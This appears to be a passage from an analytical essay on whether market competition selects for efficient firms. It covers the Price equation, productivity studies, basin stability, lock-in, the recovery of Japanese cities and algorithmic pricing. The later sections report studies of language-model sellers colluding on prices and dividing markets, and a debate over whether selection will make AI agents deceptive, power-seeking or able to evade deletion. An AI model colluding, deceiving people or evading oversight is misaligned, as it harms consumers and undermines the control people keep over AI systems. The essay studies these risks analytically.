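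Blume and Easley chose the first investor's rule to produce this result, and other rules of the same form make the equilibrium stable from every starting point. So the example shows that investors can keep bad firms in business indefinitely, but not how often they do. The size of a basin also matters, because a loss of less than a thousandth of total wealth is enough to move the market out of this one.

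### Profit maximizers that never reach equilibrium

The second part of the hypothesis can fail even when every firm maximizes profit. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, two firms each make mostly one of two goods that people like to consume together, say bread and butter. If the bread firm has too much capital, it bakes too much bread, the price of bread falls and the firm makes a loss. Meanwhile the butter firm makes a profit and expands, so in the next period there is too much butter.

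Let R be the bread firm's share of all investment. Output is then

x = R + 0.001(1 − R) and y = 0.1R + (1 − R)

and the firm's share in the next period is

R × (xʳ⁻¹ + 0.1yʳ⁻¹) / (xʳ + yʳ)

The more negative the number r is, the less willing people are to accept more of one good in place of the other. There is only one competitive equilibrium, and the two firms' shares of capital settle there if r is above −1.49.

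With r = −2, the equilibrium share is about 0.54. If the bread firm starts nearby at 0.60, the formula gives successive shares of 0.45, 0.66, 0.39 and 0.75, and the share eventually alternates between about 0.36 and 0.79. More negative values of r produce longer cycles and then chaos. As in the cobweb model, the market overcorrects, so its attractor isn't the equilibrium in the hypothesis.

With four firms, efficient ones can disappear altogether. Suppose two of the four are efficient, and some combination of them can make more of both goods than either of the other two can from the same input. If people are very unwilling to substitute one good for the other, only the two inefficient firms survive. Simulations also show that a new firm with one of the efficient technologies can lose everything even if it starts with a third of all the capital. Competition in this economy therefore undoes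 a disturbance that was an improvement.

Each efficient firm specializes, and these firms need the right division of capital between them to do well. The market can't be relied on to divide it correctly. If the efficient firms merged, one owner could do so, and the inefficient firms would vanish.

### The Price equation

To measure selection in an actual industry, one needs to separate it from changes inside firms. The standard tool comes from the population geneticist George Price. Let z be a firm's productivity (output per unit of input), and let w be its growth factor, which is its size after a year divided by its size before. A bar means an average weighted by initial market share. The change in average productivity is

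Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The first term measures selection. The covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, and it is positive if more productive firms tend to grow faster. The second term measures changes inside firms. Δz is the change in a firm's own productivity, and E is also an average weighted by market share.

Suppose an industry has three firms:

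| Firm | Share before | Productivity | Growth factor | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.500 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.483 |
| B | 0.300 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.304 |
| C | 0.200 | 1.3 | 1.10 | 0.213 |

Average productivity starts at 1.09, and the average growth factor is 1.035. The average of w × z is 1.1325, so the covariance is 1.1325 − 1.035 × 1.09 = 0.00435. Dividing by 1.035 gives a selection term of about 0.0042. Average productivity has risen to 1.0942, although no firm has become more productive.

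If each firm also becomes 2 per cent more productive through learning, the second term is 0.0219 and the average rises to 1.1161. Selection then accounts for about a sixth of the improvement. If the same growth factors continue for ten years, selection alone raises average productivity by about 4 per cent and learning alone by 22 per cent. Selection among these firms can never raise the average above 1.3, the productivity of the best firm, but learning can.

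A comparison process for this industry assigns the three growth factors to the three firms at random. Of the six possible assignments, three raise average productivity and three lower it, and the average change is close to zero. The assignment in the table gives the largest rise, but it would occur by chance one time in six. One good year in a small industry is therefore very weak evidence of selection.

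A positive selection term also doesn't show that productivity causes growth, because the equation holds whatever the cause. Firm C might be growing because it is next to a new railway station. A disturbance to the industry, or data from many similar industries, would help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a temporary subsidy moves a tenth of all trade from firm C to firm A, lowering average productivity to 1.06. If the old growth factors return when the subsidy ends, the average will recover to 1.09 in nine years. If growth is unrelated to productivity, the average will drift instead.

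### How much luck can do

In 1931, the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth rate is independent of its size, so a large firm is as likely as a small one to grow by 10 per cent. In the simplest version, growth in one year is also independent of growth in the next. A firm that loses half its customers has no tendency to regain them, so its size drifts.

Luck of this kind can make it look as though the best firms have won. Suppose many firms start at equal size, and each doubles or halves every year depending on a coin flip. After four years, one firm in sixteen has doubled every time, and together these firms have 41 per cent of all sales. Business writers could easily find traits that these firms share, even though chance alone determined their growth.

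Gibrat's law concerns firm size, so testing it doesn't settle whether growth depends on productivity. Growth could be unrelated to size and still favour the more productive firms of every size. It could also depend on size for reasons unrelated to productivity, for example because small firms have more room to expand. A test for selection on a trait needs a comparison process in which growth is independent of that trait.

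The effect of luck depends on the number of firms and how much they differ. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, found that within French manufacturing industries the standard deviation was about 20 per cent for growth rates and about 0.5 for the logarithm of productivity. If growth and productivity were unrelated, chance would typically move the average log productivity of n equal-sized firms by 0.2 × 0.5/√n in a year. That is about 1 per cent with 100 firms and 0.1 per cent with 10,000. The effect is larger if a few big firms dominate, because luck averages out less across a few firms.

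A reader of *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* noted that in biology, too, chance can outweigh an advantage if the population is small or selection is weak. The reader added that selection works best when feedback is fast and conditions stay fairly stable. A street of sandwich shops comes much closer to this than an industry with five firms that each launch a product every few years.

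### Why firms barely evolve

Even if selection among firms is real, it may not build anything complicated. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses the selection term of Price's equation to argue that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics produce very little selection pressure among corporations.

His main reason is that companies copy their traits badly. DNA passes from one generation to the next with about one error per hundred million bases, so a useful gene can spread through a population over hundreds of generations, and another gene can then build on it. A company that spins off another passes on some of its character, but a lot of that character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied.

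Suppose each round of selection improves a trait by one unit, but each new generation keeps only half of the improvement built up so far. The gain is 1 after the first round, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it never reaches 2. A change from four generations ago contributes only a sixteenth of its original effect. With perfect copying, a hundred rounds would produce a gain of 100.

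Yudkowsky's other reason is that bankruptcy carries little information. Dosi and colleagues cite evidence that about half of new firms die within five years. If the surviving half were exactly the firms with some trait, that would be one bit of selection. Many firms die for other reasons, so the true figure is lower. A complex feature of a company, such as its system for tracking millions of parcels, might take thousands of bits to specify. People designed nearly all of that, and the company's survival adds little to the explanation.

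He compares firms to stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be in the sky when we look, so the stars we see are selected for lasting. But later stars don't inherit whatever made earlier stars last, so we shouldn't expect stars to have intricate parts that help them burn longer.

The argument is convincing about complex adaptations, but it rules out less than its title suggests. Firm C in the three-firm industry has no offspring. It takes trade from the others by growing, and selection raises average productivity as long as firm C stays more productive than they are from one year to the next. This kind of selection depends on how well firms preserve their own methods, and many preserve them for decades.

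An early commenter on the essay argued that selection can have dramatic results without creating anything complex. In his example, self-copying machines have a switch that stops them from multiplying, and a single machine with a broken switch could overrun the rest. The same could happen with firms. If one firm in a hundred skips an expensive safety check, and a price war bankrupts all the others, the share of firms that skip the check rises from 1 to 100 per cent. That is only log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, well within the handful that Yudkowsky allows. So even if cumulative selection is weak, a harmful trait can spread if it is simple and some firm already has it. Whether AI systems, which people can copy exactly, meet Yudkowsky's conditions better than firms do is a separate question.

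Another commenter objected that companies copy each other's successful ideas without anything like biological reproduction. A reply pointed out that between the 1930s and the mid-1980s, few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control methods like those W. Edwards Deming promoted. The first commenter then conceded that it was too strong to say a successful idea "is likely to be" copied. Someone else suggested that what evolves is the business plan, which many companies can share, though business plans probably aren't copied very accurately.

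In the Price equation, copying belongs to the term for changes inside firms. If firms A and B adopt firm C's methods, average productivity can reach 1.3 within a year or two while market shares hardly change. Someone who looked only at the selection term would conclude that competition had almost no effect, but A and B may have copied C only because they feared losing customers to it.

### Gaps that selection leaves in place

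Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition doesn't quickly remove the inefficient ones. In a 2011 survey, *What Determines Productivity?*, the economist Chad Syverson reported that in narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes nearly twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th.

Dosi and colleagues found large gaps in Europe too. They studied 36,144 manufacturing firms, with 15,371 in France, 10,428 in the United Kingdom, 7,296 in Germany and 3,049 in the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. In the average British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the mean produced more than three times as much value per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it. Some of this difference must come from machinery, but Syverson's figure is adjusted for machinery and is still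 large.

These gaps show that selection doesn't bring firms to a narrow range of productivity. Selection could still be bringing firms closer together while new inventions spread them out just as fast. To tell whether it is, one also has to know whether the more productive firms grow.

### Do productive firms grow faster?

Dosi and colleagues first divided each industry's productivity growth into a part that came from changes within firms and a part that came from shifts between them:

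change in average = Σ (average share × change in productivity) + Σ (change in share × average productivity)

In the three-firm industry with 2 per cent learning, the part between firms is about 16 per cent of the total. The median across industries was smaller in the real data: 10 per cent in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in the United Kingdom and −1 per cent in Germany. Selection was not reliably strong in any kind of industry. In textiles, for example, the part between firms was 57 per cent in France but negative in the other three countries.

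This calculation measures a firm's share by its number of employees, which could make selection look weaker than it is. A firm that installs better machines may win customers and still need fewer workers. Dosi and colleagues acknowledge that firms compete mainly for sales, so they also looked at whether productivity predicts a firm's sales growth.

Productivity accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in firms' growth in the median French industry, 18 per cent in Germany, 15 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in the United Kingdom. Lasting, unmeasured differences between firms accounted for more. Selection was no stronger in the United States and the United Kingdom, although their markets are usually thought to be freer.

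The timing matters more than these percentages. In a typical industry, a firm that was 10 per cent more productive this year had sales growth about 2 percentage points higher, but a firm that was 10 per cent more productive last year had growth about 2 points lower. The two effects cancel out for a firm that was ahead by the same amount in both years. Sales growth was therefore associated with increases in productivity, and hardly at all with its level. Most models of selection instead work like the three-firm industry, where firm C grows fastest simply because it is the most productive.

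Even the link between a firm's growth and its gains in productivity may not be selection. If a bakery gets a rush of customers and serves them with the same staff, its sales and output per worker both rise, though it is no better at baking. Dosi and colleagues concluded that growth in earlier years did not predict later productivity, but growth could still raise productivity within the same year. They think the likely errors in their estimates exaggerate the role of productivity, which would make selection even weaker than they found.

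The study's data can't distinguish a firm that closed from one whose records are missing, so it measures selection only among firms that are still operating. It could find almost no selection even in an industry where the worst tenth of firms went bankrupt every year.

#### Efficiency and prices

Most such studies, including this one, measure productivity by the value of what a firm sells. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, avoided this by studying industries where they could observe prices and physical quantities separately. They found that firms with higher physical productivity charged lower prices, while firms with higher productivity measured by revenue charged higher prices.

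Suppose each worker at one bakery makes 120 loaves a day, which sell for £1.00 each. Each worker at a second bakery makes 100, which sell for £1.30 because the shop is in a better street. The first bakery is more efficient, but the second takes in £130 per worker against the first's £120. If both have costs of £110 per worker, the second makes twice as much profit per worker and is probably less likely to fail. A study that measures only revenue would record the second as the more productive firm.

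Foster and colleagues conclude that earlier work had mixed up two influences on survival, technical efficiency and demand, and had understated the effect of both. This counts against reading the weak link in Dosi and colleagues' data as proof that efficiency hardly matters. Selection favours profitable firms, and efficiency is only one source of profit. A firm can also survive because it has a good location, a famous name or customers who find it hard to leave.

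### Profits that don't turn into growth

Friedman's argument requires that better firms earn more and that firms that earn more expand. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), which used large samples of French and Italian industrial firms, supports the first claim much better than the second. More efficient firms were persistently more profitable, but growth was only weakly related to productivity or profitability, if at all. According to Dosi and colleagues, productivity explained only about 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in growth in that study. Their own estimates are higher, partly because their method also counts lasting differences in productivity between firms.

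One possible explanation is that owners take the profits out, as impatient owners do in Blume and Easley's model. Another is that many owners don't want a bigger firm. A baker who makes a good living from one shop may not want to manage five. In either case, the selection term in the Price equation is close to zero, even when profits differ widely between firms.

Lasting differences in profit also count against the idea that competition pulls every firm's profits to the same normal level. The economist Dennis Mueller tested this idea in the 1970s and 1980s by following the profits of large US companies over many years. He found that unusually high profits tended to fall but often stayed above average.

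In a simple model of this, each firm's profit moves part of the way towards its own long-run level every year. Suppose a company earns 11 percentage points more than the average, its long-run level is 3 points above average, and half of the remaining distance disappears each year. Its advantage falls to 7 points, then 5, then 4. If a disturbance then pushed the advantage down to zero, it would rise back towards 3. An observer who followed the company for only the first two years might predict from the fast fall that the advantage would soon be gone.

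In this case, each firm is pulled toward its own target, so the industry as a whole looks more like a system with a wide target set than one pulled strongly toward a single target. The evidence on growth and survival fits this interpretation fairly well. Competition seems to remove many of the firms that can't cover their costs, but among the remaining firms, higher productivity does little to determine which ones grow. The survivors' average productivity can then drift over a wide range unless learning or imitation moves it.

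The width of that range can change over time. In 2020, Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda reported that US businesses with a given productivity advantage over their rivals had come to expand less than they would have in the 1980s. Jobs also moved between businesses more slowly, and because differences in productivity had not shrunk, this slowdown came from the weaker response to them. An estimate of selection from the 1980s would therefore overstate how much a more productive US firm could expect to gain on its rivals thirty years later.

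## Finding how far the pull extends and which other outcomes attract

A market that has recovered from every shock on record may still fail to recover from a larger one. Finding the edge of its basin of attraction requires knowing how the market behaves from states it rarely reaches, including whether it then moves toward a different outcome.

### Measuring a basin by sampling

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed a simple way to do this for systems that one can simulate. Choose a range of starting states, pick T of them at random, run the system from each, and count the number M that end up at the target. The basin stability is S = M/T, an estimate of the chance that the system returns after a random push within that range. Its standard error is

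√(S(1 − S)/T)

With 500 runs, the error is at most about 2 percentage points, however many variables the system has. If all 20 of 20 runs return, the formula gives an error of zero, which is far too low. In such cases, *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) adds one imaginary run that counts as half a return and half a failure. The estimate becomes 20.5 out of 21, or about 98 per cent, with an error of about 3 points.

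Menck and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Amazon rainforest, where trees release water that falls again as rain. If too few trees are left, the rain fails and the rest die. Let C be the share of land that forest covers. In their model,

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC if C is above a threshold

dC/dt = −xC if C is below it

where r is the rate of growth and x the rate of death. With r = 1 and x = 0.4, a forest above the threshold settles at 60 per cent cover. If the threshold is 20 per cent, a forest that starts with anything from 0 to 100 per cent cover recovers in 80 per cent of cases. If a drier climate raises the threshold to 50 per cent, it recovers in only half of them.

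After losing a few trees, though, the forest grows back equally fast in both climates, because the threshold has no effect on growth above it. Someone who had measured only small recoveries would not notice that the edge had moved from 40 points away to 10. The number of bits of narrowing hardly changes either, falling by only log₂(80/50), or 0.7 bits, when the basin shrinks from 80 to 50 points.

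The score depends on the range of starting states. If storms never remove more than 5 points of cover, the forest recovers every time in either climate. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) therefore includes a version that samples only the states a system could reach in practice. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) points out that sampling also requires judging correctly where each run ends up. This is hard when basins are so tangled that neighbouring states lead to different outcomes.

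### History gives only one run

We can't restart the car industry from 500 different states to see where it settles. Davis and Weinstein (2004), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, explain that other equilibria are hard to detect because we see only the one the economy is in. If an industry changes permanently, a temporary shock may have pushed it over a threshold, or its costs and technology may have changed in unmeasured ways. A useful test needs a shock large enough to cross a threshold we can't see, and the shock has to end so that we can tell whether the old state returns.

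The best substitute for repeated runs is a set of similar places that suffered shocks of different sizes, such as fifty towns that lost different shares of their bakeries. This works only if the towns would stop recovering at about the same loss. If some fail to recover after losing a third of their bakeries and others only after losing two thirds, the pooled results will show a gradual decline in recovery and hide the thresholds.

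Without repeated runs, we can't infer a pull just from the fact that an industry has settled down, as urn models show.

### Urns that settle without a target

The standard Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The balls could represent the customers of two shops, with each new customer copying a randomly chosen earlier one.

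The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n is equally likely. Any particular order of k red and n − k blue draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability of k red draws is 1/(n + 1).

Every run settles, because one more ball hardly changes the share once the urn holds many. The final share varies between runs and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Someone who saw only one run, in which the red shop's share held steady at 37 per cent for decades, might look for what makes 37 per cent the natural level, even though chance set it.

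A push shows that there is no such level. If 40 of 100 balls are red, the next ball has a 40 per cent chance of being red, so the expected share stays at 40 per cent. If someone adds 20 red balls, the share rises to 50 per cent and the expected share then stays there. Adding 20 red balls to an urn of 10,000 would raise the share only from 40 to 40.1 per cent. A push therefore moves the share in an old urn very little, but the share does not tend to return to its earlier level. This resistance to change could easily be mistaken for a pull.

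Small changes to the rule produce quite different behaviour. If each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, the share approaches 50 per cent from every start and after every push. If instead the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number, the first colour drawn has a 4/5 chance of coming up again, then 9/10 and 16/17 if it keeps coming up. Eventually only one colour is ever drawn. The first colour has about a 54 per cent chance of coming up in every later draw, so the first draw often decides the result. This urn has two attractors, all red and all blue.

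### Competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied markets of this last kind, in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. His 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets out the model in detail and was the basis for his 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

Customers arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. A type R customer gets a + r × n_A from technology A and b + r × n_B from B, where a is larger than b and n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each. If r is positive, type R customers will choose B once its lead exceeds (a − b)/r. Similarly, type S customers will choose A once its lead is large enough.

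Suppose type R customers switch to B when it is 10 customers ahead, and type S customers switch to A when it is 30 ahead. Until then everyone chooses their own favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each customer. Once the lead reaches either limit, every later customer chooses the leader. A wins with probability 10/(10 + 30) = 25 per cent, and the market takes an average of 10 × 30 = 300 customers to reach a limit. Someone who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

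The effect of a push depends on when it comes. Five extra customers for A at the start raise its chance of winning to 15/40, or 37.5 per cent. The same five make no difference once B is 100 ahead, because ending B's lock-in would then take more than 90 extra customers. Arthur concluded that small taxes or subsidies can't undo such a lock-in.

If the technologies get worse or more expensive as more people adopt them, customers move to whichever is behind, and each technology's share approaches half. In the middle case, where adoption makes no difference, the shares also approach half, but nothing pulls A's lead back to zero. If A is 200 ahead after 1,000 customers, it has 60 per cent of the market. After 10,000 customers it is still 200 ahead on average, but its share is only 51 per cent. The market therefore seems to recover when measured by share, even though the size of the lead only drifts.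 The shares approach half because there are equal numbers of the two types of customer, so this recovery is not evidence about competition.

Lock-in isn't certain even when technologies improve with use. If the improvements run out before the customers' preferences are overcome, both technologies can last.

### The QWERTY dispute

Arthur's working paper includes the typewriter keyboard, an example that later became famous. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter in the 1870s so that the metal typebars would jam less often. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so each group had a reason to stay with what the others used. August Dvorak designed a rival layout in 1932, and Arthur reported that it was 35 per cent faster. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the keyboard's history to argue that a market can settle on an inferior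 standard by historical accident.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. They criticized the wartime US Navy tests that favoured it and cited a 1956 government test in which typists retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists given extra practice. If they are right, QWERTY is a bad example of a market stuck with a worse design.

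That would not show that QWERTY was the only layout that could have won. In Arthur's model, lock-in works the same way whether the winner is better, worse or equally good. Comparing countries gives some evidence of other possible outcomes. In 1983 Arthur counted forty-five countries using the Roman alphabet, three of which had a different standard layout. France's AZERTY is another example. These layouts have lasted for generations, which suggests that more than one layout can remain standard, although language differences make the countries imperfect comparisons. Driving conventions are a clearer case. Either side of the road works equally well, and each persists where drivers have adopted it. When Sweden switched from the left to the right in 1967, the new convention persisted too.

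### Japanese cities after the bombing

Firms and workers may prefer cities that other firms and workers have chosen. A city that loses enough people might therefore never get them back, like a technology that falls too far behind. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein tested this using the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which devastated some cities and left others almost untouched.

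They measured each city's size as the logarithm of its share of the national population. If a fraction ρ of a shock remains after the recovery period, a city's later growth averages (ρ − 1) times the shock. This multiplier is 0 under pure drift (ρ = 1) and −1 if the city recovers completely (ρ = 0). To separate the bombing from other wartime changes, they used only the part of each city's change in size predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings.

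Across 303 cities, the multiplier from 1947 to 1960 was −1.05 (standard error 0.10), which means the typical city had regained its relative size within 15 years of the war. With prewar growth taken into account, the multiplier was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so recovery took a little longer, but neither result fits drift.

This recovery is less surprising because many people had fled and could return home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder to explain this way, because the bombs immediately killed about 21 and 8.5 per cent of their populations. Both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer than most.

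A city's geography might fix its total size without fixing which industries it has. So Davis and Weinstein studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities, in a 2004 paper published in final form in 2008. National manufacturing output had fallen by nearly 90 per cent between 1941 and 1946, and industries in the same city often fared differently. In Nagoya, machinery output fell by more than 35 per cent relative to the rest of the country, while the city's share of metals output rose by 64 per cent.

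If some cities had tipped into a different equilibrium, the worst-hit ones should have failed to recover while the others did. In the ten cities that lost the most buildings per person, the median change in the share of national manufacturing was a fall of nearly 25 per cent from 1938 to 1948, then a rise of 40 per cent by 1969, more than the 33 per cent needed to undo a 25 per cent fall. Davis and Weinstein found no support for multiple equilibria, and concluded that a typical city regained even its specific earlier industries. They assumed that every city and industry would tip after the same percentage loss, so their test could miss thresholds that vary from place to place.

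#### What the bombs left in place

Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, give a reason to doubt that only one outcome was possible. They studied neighbourhoods within Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb destroyed almost every structure within two kilometres of the centre but spared much of the outskirts. The centre was the city's main hub again within five years. The natural advantages they could measure, such as altitude and access to water, did not explain its recovery.

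In the model, people want to live and work near others. The model fails to predict the recovery without this attraction, but including it produces at least two equilibria. People return to the centre in one equilibrium because they expect others to return, while in another the centre stays sparse because nobody expects it to recover.

The bombing drastically changed the city's buildings and population, but changed expectations much less. Survivors remembered where the centre had been, owners still had claims to their land, and the government had plans to rebuild. If expectations are part of the city's state, the bombing tested recovery from only some of the possible starting states. Takeda and Yamagishi point out that studies of wartime destruction have typically found temporary effects, while studies of other large shocks often find lasting ones. They suggest that people usually expect a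 bombed city to be rebuilt and may not expect this after other shocks. The Japanese data are therefore strong evidence against drift in city size, but weaker evidence about how far the basin extends.

### Collusion as a rival attractor

Two bakeries in a small town would each earn more if both charged £1.60 instead of £1.20, although either could gain for a while by undercutting the other. Both may keep charging £1.60 for fear that a cut would start a price war, even if they never discuss prices.

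The high price is an attractor only if sellers' pricing rules let them return to it after a price war. Under a rule that economists call a grim trigger, a seller who sees a single price cut charges the competitive price forever. The high price can be an equilibrium under this rule, but it isn't an attractor, because one mistake ends it for good. The experimental paper *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) contrasts this rule with a learning algorithm that punishes a cut and can then go back to the high price.

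In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello reported that simple pricing programs could reach such an outcome by trial and error. Two programs sold similar goods that cost 1 to make, and each chose among 15 prices. The competitive price, at which neither could gain in a single period by changing its price, was about 1.47. A monopolist would have charged about 1.93. Each program used Q-learning, keeping a table that estimated the long-run profit from each price, given the two prices charged in the previous period. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, tried random prices less and less often, and updated the table from the profits it earned.

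Nobody programmed the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. Prices still settled well above 1.47. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the earlier level. Calvano and his co-authors interpreted this as reward and punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also found high profits and reward-punishment behaviour, even after changing the learning settings more than tenfold.

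#### Mapping the whole basin

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of such programs and then switched off their learning. The average price was about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. After a forced price cut, 98 per cent of the pairs returned to their earlier prices or cycle of prices in fewer than five periods on average.

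With learning off, a pair's next prices depend only on the last price each member set, so the pair has 15 × 15 = 225 states. The researchers could therefore run each pair from every state instead of sampling. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 states led to the same outcome. If that outcome is a single combination of prices, the narrowing is log₂ 225, or 7.8 bits.

Pairs with random tables, used as a comparison, returned after a push in 70 per cent of trials, while trained pairs returned in 99 per cent. Much of the tendency to return therefore comes from two fixed rules reacting to each other, but training made the basin wider and the return faster.

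By Flint's definition, most of these trained pairs are optimizing systems, and their target is well above the competitive price. A competitive process can therefore be robust to disturbances without producing the competitive outcome. Two sellers who respond to each other within days and return to a steady price after every disturbance could be keeping the price high, even though an observer might take their behaviour as a sign of healthy competition.

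#### Recovery without punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that punishment keeps prices high. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its own price, just as it did after an undercut. A seller trying to keep prices high would have little reason to respond to a price rise that way. They also calculated each program's best plan against its partner and found that it would raise long-run profits by an average of 17.5 per cent. They argue that the programs keep prices high because they stopped experimenting before they found these better plans.

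This is compatible with the evidence on the other side. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tests price cuts that last one period, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also find that such a cut is unprofitable in 92 per cent of their pairs. They object that a clever seller would not cut once and then go back to its old behaviour. When they trained five pairs with a stopping rule like the one in the 2020 study, the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent, though five pairs are too few to show the usual size of the gain.

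The pairs recover much less well from a new rival than from a new price. Matching programs from different pairs lowered prices to about 1.53, which removed 80 per cent of the markup over the competitive price. In the 2020 study, programs that kept learning after such a swap partly rebuilt their high prices, but this took tens of thousands of periods, which would be more than a year for sellers that changed prices every hour. Within a month, such a market would recover from a price shock but not from the replacement of one seller.

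The high prices also depend on how many prices the programs can choose from. With the same amount of training, increasing the number from 15 to 200 over the same range reduced the markup from 64 to 23 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Real sellers can usually choose among more than 15 prices, so the markups in these simulations are a poor guide to what shoppers will pay.

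#### Sellers that use language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied language-model sellers, which start with general knowledge of business instead of learning pricing from nothing. They reported that these sellers also reached prices above the competitive level, and that the wording of their instructions affected how far above. They also examined whether the models reason about the risk of price wars and respond to a rival's past prices as if rewarding or punishing it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies similar analyses to its own language-model sellers.

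Collusion can take forms other than high prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) starts from a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory divided up markets by specializing in different goods, although they could not talk to each other. A study that tracked only average prices could miss such an arrangement, or its return after a disturbance.

A language-model seller's next price may depend on everything in its instructions and memory, so nobody can list all its states as one can for a table with 225 entries. An experimenter can still force its price up as well as down, or replace its rival partway through. If prices fell after both upward and downward pushes, as they did with the simpler programs, a price cut that looked like retaliation would be weak evidence that the seller was punishing a rival.

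## Applying the tests to competition in AI

Most claims about where competition takes AI concern the traits of AI systems or the pace of their development. Competition might make the systems more deceptive or harder to control, or it might keep laboratories developing them faster than is safe. The most general argument that competition could make AI systems deceptive or hard to control comes from evolutionary biology.

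### Natural selection and domestication

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. He reasoned that AI systems meet all three, because many different systems exist, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Evolution has mostly produced selfish animals, and AI generations can be much shorter than animal ones. He therefore expects competing companies and governments to end up with AI agents that deceive people and seek power.

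Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions whether or not people do the selecting. Dogs in a breeder's kennel meet them just as animals in a jungle do, but many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Today's AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a broad meaning of natural selection that includes breeding, but his conclusion holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

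The three conditions leave the direction of change open. Like a positive selection term in the Price equation, they show that a population's average will move, but not where it will settle. Domestication doesn't make AI safe, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, as some people breed dogs for fighting. The result depends on what the breeders want, which in a market means what customers will pay for.

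Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed. Passengers care about safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But competition has this effect only if customers notice a failure and know whom to blame. They do after a plane crash, but readers deceived by a sales message don't notice that anything went wrong, so they don't know there is anyone to blame.

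#### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They find it too reassuring to compare bred AI systems with farm animals. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control a cow, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might affect whether people can control them. Many parties also handle a system, and they may select for different traits. Its developer may select for docility, and a platform that uses it may then select for whatever holds people's attention.

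In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. He adds that thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many types of dog, and that having many selectors likewise makes AI systems less likely to converge on one type.

That second answer works only if the selectors' tastes differ. Müller and colleagues mention cannabis, which growers bred for more of its active ingredient, THC. Growers who never met could all breed the plant in the same direction because their customers wanted the same thing. If most platforms earn money from attention, they could push AI systems in one direction too.

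Boudry says that such harms come from human aims like profit, as with addictive cigarettes, rather than from blind evolution. This distinction matters for predicting whether an AI system will try to preserve itself, but Flint's definition depends only on where a system goes and whether it returns there after a disturbance. If one cigarette maker cut the nicotine and lost its smokers to the others, the average cigarette would soon be as addictive as before, whatever anyone intended.

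All these writers agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Attempts to delete them would favour the copies best at avoiding deletion, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won.

#### What exact copying changes

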